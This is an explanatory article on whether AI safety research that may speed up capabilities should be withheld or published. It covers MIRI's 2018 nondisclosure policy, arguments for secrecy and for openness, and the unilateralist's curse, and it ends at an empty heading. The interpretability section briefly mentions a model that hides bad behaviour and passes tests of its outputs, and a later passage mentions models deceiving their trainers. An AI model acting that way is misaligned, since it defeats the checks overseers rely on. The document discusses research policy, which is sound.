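# Whether to withhold AI safety research that could advance AI capabilities

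## How safety research can speed up AI, and who disagrees about publishing it

AI safety research aims to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing harm, whether by accident, by misuse or because people lose control of them. Some of it also makes those systems more powerful. Training a chatbot to follow instructions makes it less likely to misbehave, but also makes it a product people will pay for. A study of how a neural network handles text may show an engineer how to build a cheaper one. Competitors can read published papers too, so researchers disagree about whether to publish such work, delay it, or share it only with people they trust.

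The people most inclined to withhold results think that AI could be catastrophic for humanity, and that anything that speeds up the arrival of powerful systems leaves less time to prevent this. Most people with conventional training in machine learning, the branch of AI in which systems learn from data, publish routinely. This division isn't strict, though, and some of the strongest arguments for publishing come from people who are very afraid of AI.

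### Safety and capabilities

Capabilities are what an AI system can do, and capabilities research extends them. Safety research is harder to define. Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, divide it into four areas ("x-risk" is short for existential risk, one that could permanently curtail humanity's potential). Robustness work helps a system withstand attackers and unusual situations. Monitoring work detects misuse and hidden functions. Alignment work makes the system itself less hazardous, for example less dishonest or less inclined to seek power. Systemic safety work addresses hazards in the system's surroundings, such as malicious uses of AI. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), an international document, defines safety research more broadly, to include risk assessment and the specification, design and verification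 of trustworthy systems. Under that definition, safety research includes much of the ordinary engineering that no developer would want to do without.

Part of what looks like a side effect of safety research may be capabilities research labeled as safety work. *Safetywashing* (2024) points out that people tend to treat whatever a safety team or a famous safety researcher releases as safety work, and that grant applicants have a reason to describe capabilities advances in the language of safety.

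Hendrycks and Mazeika distinguish safety gains from capability gains by measuring both, rather than by how the research is labelled. Starting from model A, a researcher might produce model B, which scores better on some safety property and has the same general capabilities, or model C, which is better on both. They call the gain in general capabilities from A to C a capabilities externality; a shorter word for it is spillover. Their example is anomaly detection, which means getting a model to notice inputs unlike anything it has seen. On ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition, more accurate models also tend to be better at spotting anomalies, so a researcher can raise the safety score just by building a better classifier. Other methods raise it with little effect on accuracy. Hendrycks and Mazeika object that when both scores rise together, nobody can tell from the safety score whether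 the world is any safer. They don't regard capability gains as bad in themselves, since a more intelligent model can avoid mistakes as well as do more damage.

### Interpretability, human feedback and scaling laws

Most of the argument about publishing concerns a few lines of work, including interpretability. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines interpretability as the effort to understand what a neural network has learned and why it behaves as it does. "Mechanistic" interpretability looks for the algorithms inside the network. Developers specify how a network learns but not what it learns, and a model that hides bad behaviour could pass tests of its outputs. According to the survey, it is still unclear whether current methods can catch such a model.

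To train a chatbot with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a developer has people compare the chatbot's answers, trains a separate "reward model" to predict their preferences, and then trains the chatbot to give answers that the reward model scores highly.

The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) defines a scaling law as a systematic relationship between a model's performance and its size, or the data, time or computing power that went into it. It is usually a fitted power law, in which each tenfold increase in the model's size reduces its error, measured above some floor, by about the same proportion. A safety researcher can use the curve to forecast how good future models will be, and a company can use it to decide how large a model to pay for.

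### From a safety paper to a stronger model

Safety research speeds up AI most directly when developers reuse its techniques. Researchers proposed reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains AI on human preferences, as a way to make AI do what people want. Developers have applied the same training to summarising, answering questions and writing code, tasks for which Hendrycks and Mazeika remark that users prefer smarter models. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, a paper from an Oxford institute, also uses RLHF as its example of a safety technique that improves performance.

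Understanding how AI models work can suggest better designs, even when the researchers weren't looking for them. The forum post *Interpretability Externalities Case Study* gives the example of two papers on H3 and Hyena, architectures for handling long texts with less computation. Both papers credit work by the AI company Anthropic on "induction heads", small circuits that let a model continue a pattern from earlier in a text. The post's author doubted that the two papers would bring powerful AI much closer.

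Safety work can also attract investment by making a product more useful. Paul Christiano, who worked on RLHF at OpenAI, defended that research in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. In the comments, one critic credited most of ChatGPT's success to RLHF and guessed that the chatbot had drawn about $10 billion of extra investment into AI. Christiano disputed the credit given to RLHF and guessed that never releasing ChatGPT would have delayed powerful AI by one to four weeks.

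Safety research can also speed up AI by showing that something is possible. Many researchers thought it impractical to train AI on costly human judgements until a working demonstration in 2017 showed laboratories that it could be done. Rivals can benefit from such a result without seeing the code or a description of the method. Once they know that an approach works, they can spend money on it without fearing a dead end, so cutting the details out of a paper does little to prevent this.

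People disagree about how much safety research speeds up AI in these ways, and most deeply about the effects of understanding how networks work. In the comments on *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research*, a LessWrong post, one person argued that the knowledge needed to control a network is roughly the knowledge needed to improve it, just as the quantum mechanics used for reactors can't be separated from that used for bombs. If so, interpretability has been harmless so far only because it hasn't worked very well, and it will become dangerous as it succeeds. Another commenter replied that improving a network's performance is hard even for the many people who try to do it all day, so people with a different aim will seldom do it by accident. Both claims are consistent with the few recorded capability gains from interpretability, so that record alone can't settle the dispute.

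### Why faster progress can count as a cost

Some AI researchers are troubled by safety improvements that also make AI more capable, though in most fields of engineering such improvements would be welcome. The researchers' backgrounds help explain why. Effective altruism is a movement whose members use evidence and argument to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers, and many of them have concluded that preventing an AI catastrophe is among the top priorities. The rationalist community overlaps with it and grew up around LessWrong and the writings of Eliezer Yudkowsky, who argues that AI smarter than humans would by default kill everyone. Here, "community-recruited" researchers are those who entered AI safety through either group, and "conventionally trained" researchers are those who came through university departments and company laboratories and adopted their publishing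 habits.

If powerful AI is likely to be catastrophic unless someone first learns how to make it safe, the safety methods have to arrive before the dangerous systems. Suppose a paper brings the necessary safety methods *s* weeks closer and the dangerous systems *c* weeks closer. The paper helps if *s* is larger than *c* and does harm if *c* is larger, however good the research is. Someone who expects no catastrophe has no reason to count *c* against the paper, because to them it means getting new medicines and better software a little earlier.

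Even a small *c* can matter a great deal to someone who fears extinction. In the same LessWrong discussion, one participant guessed, without giving a derivation, that publishing norms could change the speed of capabilities progress by roughly 10 per cent, and that this might shift the chance of everyone dying by 0.1 to 1 per cent, depending on how likely one thought catastrophe was. With about eight billion people alive, a tenth of a percentage point is eight million expected deaths. The other participant agreed that norms could matter a good deal, but argued that cautious norms would also slow interpretability research and, on balance, raise the risk of catastrophe.

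This reasoning draws on an older idea called differential technological development, which means advancing protective technology ahead of dangerous technology. The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed it in a 2002 paper, which Nielsen (2024) quotes and criticises at length in *Notes on Differential Technological Development*. Bostrom thought it was probably impossible to stop a feasible technology with large commercial potential. He thought it more realistic to influence how fast different technologies arrive, and perhaps in what order, so that vaccines and sensors, for example, come before new biological weapons. The reference article *Differential progress* presents the proposal as an alternative to slowing technology as a whole. The idea circulated for years mainly among effective altruists and people in related circles, until Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues examined when and how it could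 be put into practice in *Differential technology development preprint on the concept*.

Applied to AI, the idea gives safety researchers the goal of advancing protection and as little else as possible, but it helps much less in deciding which work qualifies. Nielsen gives the example of a missile shield, which looks purely defensive but could make a country more willing to strike first by protecting it from retaliation. Bostrom, who introduced the concept, listed superintelligence itself in a 2002 paper among the technologies worth having early, because it could help control the risks of nanotechnology. Nielsen suspects that few people today would class work on superintelligence as protective. Careful people can certainly disagree about whether RLHF is protective, too.

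### The habits of machine learning

Conventionally trained researchers work in a field that values openness more than most sciences do. They post papers on public preprint servers, often before peer review, and present them at large annual conferences, which matter more than journals. *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research* (Whittlestone and Ovadya, 2019) cites the backlash when *Nature Machine Intelligence* launched as a closed-access journal, and the growing number of conferences that conduct peer review in public and require the release of code and data. Openness spreads the benefits of research and lets others build on it. It also helps researchers' careers by making their work easier to read and cite.

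AI researchers often fall short of the norm of openness. Whittlestone and Ovadya observe that few laboratories always release a system that others can run, and that papers often lack the models, data or code needed to replicate them easily. The reasons are frequently practical or commercial. The field therefore already withholds some work, but researchers disagree about whether danger is a good reason to do so. In February 2019, OpenAI cited malicious applications when it declined to release the full version of its language model GPT-2 at once, and prominent researchers attacked the decision as futile or as a bid for publicity. That dispute was about misuse, and a researcher who agrees to keep a tool from forgers might well see nothing wrong with publishing a paper whose only fault is that it helps others build better models.

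Within this culture, spillover can even seem like the goal of the research. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, an essay from Stanford, urges researchers to look for methods with a clear path from analysing a model to improving it. It gives the example of research on attention mechanisms, the parts of a model that determine which earlier words it draws on, which led to many fundamental improvements. Someone worried that faster progress leaves less time before a catastrophe would see the same history as a warning.

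### The four positions

Advocates of withholding by default would keep results internal unless someone makes a case for release, as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, decided to do in 2018. Others also fear advanced AI but would publish nearly everything, because they believe open work speeds up safety far more than capabilities. Those who defend open publication as normal science do not count faster progress as a harm, and surveys suggest wide support among machine-learning researchers for sharing methods. Supporters of selective publication would decide on each result by weighing its expected safety benefit against how much they expect it to advance capabilities.

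A person's background only tends to predict their position. Hendrycks and Mazeika were at two American universities and wrote an ordinary machine-learning paper, but they advise safety researchers to avoid adding to general capabilities where they can. (Hendrycks held fellowships at the time from the US National Science Foundation and from Open Philanthropy, a funder with roots in effective altruism, so his own background was mixed.) They also drew up a questionnaire for authors to attach to their papers. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023) answers the question about the balance between safety and capabilities by stating that all capabilities ideas were deliberately removed from the text, which leaves readers unable to tell what was removed.

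There are exceptions on the other side too. *Considerations for trading off capabilities and safety impacts of AI research*, a proposal posted among community-recruited researchers, reported some consensus that people doing safety work within mainstream machine learning need not worry much about spillover, since somebody else would probably produce the same advance within six months. The author mostly agreed, but admitted that the worry had influenced their choice of projects. In the LessWrong discussion of interpretability, an academic with students at the University of Melbourne argued for recruiting university researchers into safety as aggressively as possible. The academic reasoned that these researchers would publish anyway, and that although they would drift towards work useful for both safety and capabilities, this was still better than the pure capabilities papers they were already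 writing. The academic also noted that successful recruitment would weaken the forum's influence over what people publish.

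## The case for withholding by default

In November 2018 MIRI, a nonprofit in Berkeley, announced that it would keep most of its researchers' discoveries internal, a policy it called "nondisclosed-by-default". It would release a result only if someone explicitly decided to, usually because they expected a specific benefit to safety. Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, wrote the announcement under his own name with help from several colleagues. He wanted to explain his view of the decision and did not claim that any rational person in his position would have to make the same one.

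### MIRI's reasons

The kind of research MIRI was doing helps explain the policy. Soares called it "deconfusion", which means finding concepts clear enough that people can think about a subject without constantly talking nonsense. His example is infinity, which confused the best mathematicians of 1700 but which a twenty-year-old can now handle. MIRI hoped to do the same for ideas like "optimisation", so that whoever eventually built very powerful AI would understand what they were building.

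Soares thought nobody could tell in advance whether success in alignment research would also make AI more capable. The insights might be like interval arithmetic, in which a computer works with a lower and an upper bound instead of a single number. For example, if a number is between 4 and 9, the computer gives its square root as between 2 and 3. This keeps rounding errors within known limits but doesn't make computers faster. If alignment insights are like that, MIRI should share them as widely as it can. But they might be like probability theory, which was central to how people discovered machine learning. Probability theory alone can't identify cats in photographs, and an engineer can build a program that does so without thinking much about probability. An insight of that kind might take five or ten years to show its uses, so Soares favoured waiting before sharing, possibly for a very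 long time.

He granted that there is less reason to worry if powerful AI is close, because new theory would have little time to influence how anyone builds it. But people at MIRI disagreed about how close it was, and he didn't want a policy that was safe only if powerful AI was very close.

One could say much the same of almost any basic research, and being unable to rule out a dangerous use is weak evidence that there will be one. But Soares's argument doesn't require the danger to be likely if waiting does little harm. Most of his other arguments are reasons to think that waiting did MIRI little harm, or even helped it.

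MIRI expected secrecy to help its researchers think. Soares wrote that researchers who plan to publish flinch away from ideas whose effect on capabilities they haven't worked out, which may include most of the deep ones. They usually haven't worked it out because doing so takes effort. When MIRI set up retreats and rooms in which everyone knew that nothing would be shared outside, researchers reported thinking more freely and brainstorming more widely. This evidence is thin because it consists of the impressions of people, including Soares, who already believed that their ideas might be dangerous. Researchers without that fear presumably have no such inhibition to remove. For MIRI's own staff, however, it made sense to wait until somebody wanted to publish an idea before checking whether it was dangerous, even if most of the fears later turned out to be silly.

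Soares also thought outsiders would lose little. He compared MIRI's work so far to Michael Faraday's laboratory notes, hundreds of pages of intuitions about electromagnetism that James Clerk Maxwell later expressed in three lines of mathematics. Most scientists could safely skip the notes and wait for the equations. MIRI's best-known recent result, logical induction, was a theory of how to assign sensible probabilities to unproved mathematical statements. Machine-learning engineers had no use for it, and Soares kept meeting readers who had misunderstood why MIRI cared about it. He preferred to spend his time on research rather than on explaining half-formed ideas.

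This argument is in tension with the fear of advancing capabilities, because outsiders who can't use the results can't build stronger AI with them either. The two claims are consistent only if the results are useless now but may become powerful later. In that case, a great deal depends on whether MIRI would notice the change in time.

Soares answered that waiting keeps the choice open, because a published paper can't be recalled. MIRI could hold back a result today and release it next year, either to everyone or to a few trusted groups, and by then it would know more about where the result led. *Inoculating science against potential pandemics and information hazards* applies the same reasoning to biology, where a single well-meaning scientist can make a dangerous technique permanently public. One of its paragraphs deliberately omits citations, because even a link to something already public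 makes it a little easier to find.

But Soares acknowledged that delay also has drawbacks, because the later MIRI released a result, the less time others would have to build on it and the more likely someone else would be to duplicate the work independently.

MIRI listed five costs and expected them to be substantial:

- It would have a harder time attracting and judging new researchers, because it would have fewer chances to try out collaborations.
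- Researchers elsewhere would no longer benefit from its insights as they arose.
- Visitors and outside scholars would give it less feedback.
- Donors would find it harder to tell whether the work deserved support.
- Keeping secrets would take administrative effort and have social costs.

Soares hoped to make up part of the loss in recruitment and wasn't very worried about the loss to outside researchers. He expected MIRI to bear most of the other drawbacks in full. These drawbacks had kept MIRI from adopting the policy years earlier. By 2018 it had more money and had decided that others were already doing plenty of outreach. So the policy suited an organisation with donors who trusted it and little wish to persuade the wider field. It would hurt a doctoral student who needs publications, or a new group trying to recruit, much more.

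### A closed network

In April 2023 Soares applied similar reasoning to interpretability. In *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous*, he praised the field and guessed that it was not yet close to insights that would significantly improve capabilities. Keeping its research private then would have hindered the field's growth, which he thought important. But he expected that if interpretability succeeded well enough to matter, it would lead to serious capability improvements before it saved anyone, and that researchers would need to start keeping their work private before those improvements appeared.

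For that stage he wanted a network spanning several organisations, whose members would share freely with one another and promise not to use what they learned to advance capabilities. He accepted that this would slow research. He also thought anyone campaigning for secrecy should start with the people who openly work on making AI more powerful.

Soares did not say how the network would run. A commenter suggested non-disclosure agreements, central lists of trusted people and organisations, common security levels and perhaps a forum off the public internet. Another commenter objected that interpretability advances through software tools as well as insights, and that tools improve when thousands of people use them, report problems and fix small faults. That commenter would accept capabilities arriving six months sooner if it meant everyone could easily look inside their own models. By this argument,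 a closed network is reasonable for a field that depends on a few big ideas but works poorly when progress depends on a widely used software package.

Members of the network would also have to recognise dangerous insights before publishing them, which Soares argued in 2018 is very hard to do.

### The argument from sequential time

In May 2024 the alignment researcher Tamsin Leake argued that people should keep nearly all ideas about AI to private conversations between trusted alignment researchers, without waiting for a dangerous moment to arrive. Leake thought almost no research helps alignment more than it helps capabilities. Leake applied this argument even to ideas that are already public, because a public idea can be more or less widely known. If an idea has reached 85 per cent of the people who could use it, Leake saw no reason to raise that to 87 per cent.

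Leake's argument rests on the claim that alignment is the harder problem and so needs more sequential working time. Extra staff and money do little to speed up sequential work, because nobody can begin the next step until someone has understood the last one. Testing a chatbot, by contrast, goes faster with more people, because each tester can examine a different behaviour.

Soares gives a simplified example. Suppose making advanced AI safe takes 1,000 person-years of research. People can do 900 of these in parallel, in pieces of five years each. The other 100 consist of four pieces that each take 25 years, however many people help. If dangerous AI is 26 years away, there is just enough time. Now suppose some research completes all 900 years of the parallel work but brings dangerous AI two years closer. Only 24 years remain, so the four long pieces can't be finished.

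Leake thinks most safety papers hardly bring the necessary safety methods any closer, because they speed up work that was not delaying those methods. The *s* of the previous section is then almost zero, so these papers are harmful even if *c*, the time by which they hasten dangerous systems, is small.

The example depends heavily on the numbers Soares chose. If dangerous AI were 30 years away, losing two years would do no harm, and if it were ten years away, the long pieces could not be finished in time with or without secrecy. Nobody knows how much alignment work has to be done in sequence. Soares's evidence comes from the history of fields such as quantum physics, which seem to him to have needed new generations of researchers to replace bad concepts. Others reply that there are too few safety researchers to speed up capabilities much.

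Sequential time can also count against secrecy. If each step has to wait for the one before it, a researcher who hides a completed step delays anyone they haven't told who might have taken the next one. Leake accepted that secrecy would make alignment harder but thought it still better than open publication. He admitted that no infrastructure for private sharing existed, and advised people to keep their ideas to themselves in the meantime. Researchers who follow that advice can't build on each other's steps, which makes it harder to save sequential time.

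### Passing on other people's hazards

Private sharing works only if the people who hear a secret keep it. Alignment researchers hold very different views of how AI works, so an idea that alarms one may seem trivial or plainly wrong to another, who might then see no harm in refuting it in a public post. One contributor to the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for such researchers, proposed a norm against spreading what a colleague considers hazardous, even if you think the colleague is mistaken. The forum's word for such information is "exfohazard", meaning information that is harmless to the person who knows it but dangerous once widely known.

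One argument for withholding by default is that somebody's view of AI is probably close to correct, but nobody can be sure whose. If everyone shares whatever looks harmless to them, the dangerous ideas will get out along with the silly ones, or people will anticipate this and stop talking to anyone who disagrees with them.

The proposed norm exempts anything you already knew or later discover for yourself. Without this exception, any stranger could forbid you to talk about birds by declaring birds a hazard. The exception is imperfect, since a hint can lead a researcher to an idea that then feels like their own.

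### The unilateralist's curse

Even if nearly everyone withholds a result, one person can still publish it. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) analyses what happens when several people can each take an action that affects everyone, and each acts on their own judgement. In its model, they all want what is best for the world and differ only in their estimates of the action's value. The action then happens whenever the most optimistic person favours it, and the more people there are, the more the highest estimate tends to exceed the true value.

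Suppose that publishing a result would be mildly harmful, with a true value of −1. Each person who knows the result estimates that value with a random error that follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and publishes if their estimate is above zero. This requires an error of more than +1, which has a probability of about 16 per cent, so each person has about an 84 per cent chance of holding back. If their errors are independent, the chance that all *N* people hold back is about 0.84 to the power of *N*.

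| People who could publish | Chance that someone does |
|---|---|
| 1 | 16% |
| 4 | 50% |
| 10 | 82% |
| 20 | 97% |

No one in this example is selfish, careless or biased towards optimism. In practice, errors are rarely independent. Researchers who read the same forum tend to make the same mistakes, so twenty of them may behave more like five independent researchers.

Bostrom and colleagues suggest that people in this situation should share their reasoning, vote, defer to an existing institution, or demand more evidence before acting alone. Under their assumptions about how common good and bad initiatives are, each of four people should act only if they estimate the initiative's value at more than 1, rather than more than 0. In the example above, this higher threshold cuts the chance of a harmful release from 50 per cent to about 9 per cent. But if the result is in fact worth +1, the chance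 that all four withhold it rises from almost zero to about 6 per cent.

*Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* gives a more hopeful analysis. A sensible person recognises that their own decision counts only if everyone else has chosen silence, which is some evidence that the others know better. In the essay's example, 15 people each have impressions that are right 75 per cent of the time. If they all follow their impressions, a harmful paper is almost certain to appear. If they all reason strategically, the essay's formulas put the chance at about 43 per cent. A majority vote brings it below 2 per cent. Talking to one another therefore helps far more than reasoning strategically alone, although it means sharing the information that may be hazardous.

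The curse also works in reverse when any one person can block an action, because the most pessimistic person then decides and the group does too little. If twenty people each held a veto over a result with a true value of +1, at least one would veto it 97 per cent of the time. The norm about colleagues' hazards gives people vetoes of this sort, and its exception for independent discovery keeps those vetoes from accumulating.

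*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* takes up a concession that Bostrom and colleagues made in the original paper, that history does not clearly support discouraging people from acting alone. Much progress came from mavericks whom their contemporaries would have stopped. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers about the Vietnam War, and most people with access to them would presumably have voted against it. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures. They add that earlier scholars may have been so deferential that they benefited from a push to act alone, which is less likely to be true of scientists now.

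Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, thinks institutions usually keep the unilateralist's curse under control. A chemist with a promising malaria drug can safely send it on despite doubts about side effects, because later trials should catch them. He thinks the curse matters most for rare disasters, poorly regulated fields and new technologies, and says future AI falls into all three categories. This seems right, at least for AI research, because no later stage of testing will catch a paper that helps a competitor build a stronger model.

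### What silence buys if others can find the same thing

Nuclear physicists once tried to withhold their results. In the 1930s Leó Szilárd foresaw that a nuclear chain reaction could produce a bomb, and persuaded colleagues to hold back many sensitive findings. Katja Grace studied the episode for MIRI, which summarised her conclusions in *New report* (2015). The effort largely ended when the French physicist Frédéric Joliot-Curie declined to suppress a paper on the neutrons that fission releases, and several countries then began weapons programmes. Grace concluded that Szilárd had probably slowed the German project somewhat, but that this may not have mattered because the German project fell far behind the American one for other reasons.

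Joliot-Curie's refusal was enough to end the secrecy, as the unilateralist's curse would predict. But he wasn't the only person who could have made the discovery. Bostrom and colleagues recount that in 1939 Joseph Rotblat, in Poland, also noticed the extra neutrons, vowed to tell no one, and correctly assumed that scientists elsewhere were doing similar experiments. If Joliot-Curie had kept quiet, the secrecy would have lasted only until one of them published.

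Publishing can't be undone, but withholding doesn't keep a result secret for good either, which weakens the claim that release can wait. How long a result stays secret depends on how soon somebody else finds it, and in most of science that may take a long time. Clancy, in *How common is independent discovery?*, reviews surveys and databases which suggest that for 2 to 3 per cent of scientific papers, someone else independently makes the same discovery at about the same time. If that is the chance each year that someone else publishes an abandoned idea, the idea has a 54 to 67 per cent chance of staying unpublished for twenty years. Mathematics during the Cold War is consistent with this. The American mathematician Persi Diaconis struggled with one problem for twenty years before he learned, as the Soviet Union opened up, that mathematicians there had done a lot of work on such problems.

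These figures cover all ideas alike, but Clancy reports that independent discovery is relatively common for ideas that people know will be big. AI is also far more crowded than most of the fields he covers. Some safety researchers assume that somebody else in mainstream machine learning would make the same advance within six months. If so, withholding an obvious improvement to language models would delay it by six months at most, while withholding an unusual theory of the kind MIRI was developing could delay it by decades. The irreversibility argument is therefore much stronger for MIRI's research than for work close to what the large laboratories already do.

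Whether to withhold a result also depends on who would misuse it. *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis et al., 2018) points out that if the dangerous users are few and highly skilled, researchers can share easily found results widely, because those users probably know them already or soon will. If the dangerous users are numerous and unskilled, even an easily found result may be worth withholding, since many of them would never find it alone. Advocates of withholding in AI mostly fear a small number of rich companies with excellent researchers. Withholding an easy result from these companies achieves little, and it also keeps the result from safety researchers with fewer resources. Withholding a hard result could achieve more, because even those companies might take years to find it.

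## The case for publishing made by researchers who fear advanced AI

Researchers who fear advanced AI but still publish nearly everything accept that safety work somewhat advances AI capabilities. They think secrecy would do much more harm to safety research.

### Neel Nanda's advice

A LessWrong post in April 2023 collected several researchers' views on whether to publish mechanistic interpretability research. Neel Nanda, who later led Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, thought that choosing what to study mattered much more than deciding what to publish. In his view, if publishing a result would do harm, the researcher would probably have done better to study something with a clearer benefit to safety. Stephen Casper, another respondent, also thought it was often best to avoid work that is too risky to publish.

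Nanda also wanted researchers in the young field to earn status by understanding models rigorously, and said he would be sad if they earned it by making models better.

Before publishing, he would ask whether a result would directly help a capabilities researcher without adding to anyone's understanding of how models work. He would ignore indirect effects, such as drawing people who are excited about capabilities into the field, or making a basic discovery that somebody else later builds on. He thought these effects were too hard to track, and that researchers who tried to track them would become unable to act.

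Nanda told newcomers to "chill out". Someone working alone on a first project, without a mentor, will probably not produce good research, let alone accidentally advance capabilities. He thought such people should spend their time learning and finding out whether they enjoy the work.

The advice to beginners seems right, but ignoring indirect effects is harder to justify, because an effect that is hard to track isn't necessarily small. Soares's main worry at MIRI was that the uses of a theoretical insight might take five or ten years to become clear, and someone asking Nanda's question would miss such an insight. Nanda's defence is that almost any basic finding might help somebody eventually, so a researcher who took that possibility seriously could publish very little, while he thought interpretability needed to become a large field that included many academics. He called "do no harm" an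 unrealistically high standard.

Choosing safer projects also works only if safer projects exist. If controlling a network takes roughly the same knowledge as improving it, the most important safety work will always be risky to publish. Nanda accepted that a real understanding of models would help with both, but still thought interpretability was much better on balance than most capabilities work.

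Nanda's question has become more pressing as his own research has changed. He had earlier hoped to reverse-engineer models completely, but in a July 2025 interview with Rob Wiblin he described interpretability as one useful tool among many. That December, he explained in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) that his team now prefers work it can test on today's models, using measurable tasks connected to a safety goal. Methods shown to work on today's models are more likely to interest the companies that sell those models.

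### Why a stray idea rarely helps

In the replies to Leake's *Please stop publishing ideas/insights/research about AI* (2024), several people who shared the fear of catastrophe gave reasons to expect little spillover into capabilities. Capabilities researchers already have more ideas than they can try. Each has a favourite plan, and an outsider will rarely talk them out of it without strong experimental results or a reputation for being right. Knowing which ideas work would be more useful to them, but finding that out takes experiments that most safety researchers never run.

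The same commenters made an exception for tested improvements. One of them advised safety researchers who happen to find a trick that makes training cheaper, and who confirm it in small experiments, to think again before publishing it. But he thought that anyone who goes out of their way to run such tests should notice that they have started doing capabilities research.

He also argued that safety researchers need outside criticism more than capabilities researchers do. Someone trying to improve a model can make a change and see whether its error falls, but someone with a theory of how a model might deceive its trainers has no comparable test and so depends on other people to find the mistakes. Leake had suggested that people who focus on alignment may reason better than others and so need fewer outside ideas, but even if they do, good reasoning is a poor substitute for testing a theory.

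Another commenter worried that people who are afraid to talk about capabilities become afraid to think about them. MIRI's researchers reported thinking more freely under secrecy, but they could talk to one another. People who followed Leake's advice to keep their ideas to themselves would be afraid and would have nobody to discuss those ideas with.

### Tools that improve with use

A forum member who writes as 1a3orn replied to Soares's *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous* with the objection that interpretability tools improve when thousands of people use them. 1a3orn thought that people underestimate the downsides of secrecy because they picture interpretability as a theory that a few researchers will one day complete.

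1a3orn compared the field to cars and guns, which improved through thousands of small changes after people began using them. More recently, users of PyTorch, a free software library for building neural networks, have corrected single lines of its documentation and rewritten whole parts of the library. 1a3orn hoped for an interpretability package that everyone would use alongside PyTorch.

1a3orn acknowledged that the field must be a mixture of insights and tools, and the argument covers only the tools. The argument also depends on what users would do. Most people who build neural networks want them to perform better, so they would probably use and improve the package mainly for that purpose. Safety benefits only if some of them also look for signs of danger, or if the tools they build for other purposes happen to be good at detecting it.

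### Recruiting academics

An academic at the University of Melbourne wanted to recruit university researchers aggressively because they thought alignment research needed to speed up by several orders of magnitude. They thought this was unlikely without the help of many existing academics and students, including mathematicians and physicists. They expected colleagues in machine learning to switch to safety if the work was interesting or likely to bring them status.

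Academics get status from public papers, so a field that published nothing could offer them little. Another participant had found that experienced academics often thought mechanistic interpretability was too ambitious, and the participant expected published successes to change their minds. Someone replying to Leake added that academic support had been important for AI policy and that secrecy would make that support much harder to win.

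The argument depends on what the recruits would otherwise do. Suppose a professor's usual paper adds one unit of capabilities, while a paper useful for both safety and capabilities adds half a unit. Recruiting the professor then slows capabilities by half a unit per paper and also advances safety. But if the professor would otherwise have worked on pure mathematics, recruiting them speeds up capabilities by half a unit per paper. The argument therefore works well for colleagues who already publish in machine learning, and less well for mathematicians and physicists.

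One critic objected that the prestige capabilities researchers award goes mostly to work that helps them. The critic preferred invitation-only workshops, which carry less risk but would reach far fewer people.

### The headcount argument

A commenter whom others in Leake's thread called Ryan, apparently Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, made a more general argument. He thought that more than ten times as many people were working on capabilities as on safety. If the two groups were equally able, he argued, moving every safety researcher to capabilities full time would speed up capabilities research by less than 10 per cent. If they all stopped publishing instead, and this halved their productivity, safety research would slow by 50 per cent.

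The amount of safety work finished before dangerous AI arrives is the rate of work multiplied by the time available. Suppose there is one safety researcher for every ten capabilities researchers, and published safety work advances capabilities as much as capabilities work does. Publishing is then like adding an eleventh capabilities researcher to every ten, so progress is 1.1 times as fast and the time available shrinks to 1/1.1, or 91 per cent, of what it would otherwise be. If safety work advances capabilities only a tenth as much, progress is 1.01 times as fast and 99 per cent of the time remains.

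| Policy | Rate of safety work | Time available | Safety work finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish, with spillover as large as capabilities work | 100% | 91% | 91% |
| Publish, with a tenth of that spillover | 100% | 99% | 99% |
| Secrecy that halves the rate | 50% | 100% | 50% |
| Secrecy that lowers the rate by 5% | 95% | 100% | 95% |

These numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured how much secrecy would slow safety research as a whole. But if secrecy halves the rate of safety research, withholding is better only when the average safety researcher advances capabilities more than ten capabilities researchers do. Even 1a3orn's bargain, in which capabilities gain an extra six months over five years, speeds them up by only 10 per cent, the same as in the first row.

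The first row probably exaggerates the harm. In an earlier forum discussion, a researcher who had done early work on human feedback guessed that 10 per cent more people working on capabilities would speed up progress by only about 3 per cent, because researchers duplicate one another's work and progress also depends on computing power. He also guessed that if a tenth of all researchers worked on safety and none of them worried about spillover, they would speed up progress by less than 1 per cent. He admitted that these were rough guesses, but they put the likely loss of time near the second row.

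He was more cautious about building larger models to study their dangers sooner. This advances capabilities on purpose, so the effect is bigger, and much of the safety work could wait until such models exist anyway.

Leake rejects this kind of weighing and thinks research that helps capabilities more than alignment is a step in the wrong direction, and that the size of the step hardly matters. The human-feedback researcher would rather have ten units of safety progress and one unit of capabilities progress than one unit of safety progress alone, assuming each unit takes about the same labour. He thinks refusing the larger safety gain because of a small side effect treats a question of quantity as a matter of principle.

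A contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum modelled this trade as a ratio. Let *S* be all the safety research in the world and *C* all the capabilities research, and suppose a good outcome is more likely when *S*/*C* is higher. A project that adds *s* units of safety and *c* units of capabilities raises the ratio whenever *s*/*c* is greater than *S*/*C*. If 3 per cent of the world's AI research effort goes into safety, even a project that is half safety and half capabilities raises the ratio.

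The result depends on the assumption that the ratio of safety to capabilities research decides what happens. A critic pointed out that a hundred capabilities researchers might cause a disaster before ten thousand safety researchers had found a way to prevent it. People might also become alarmed as dangerous AI approaches and put, say, 60 per cent of all research into safety. A project split evenly between safety and capabilities would then lower the ratio, so somebody who expects such a shift has more reason to be careful now.

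### Where the calculation breaks down

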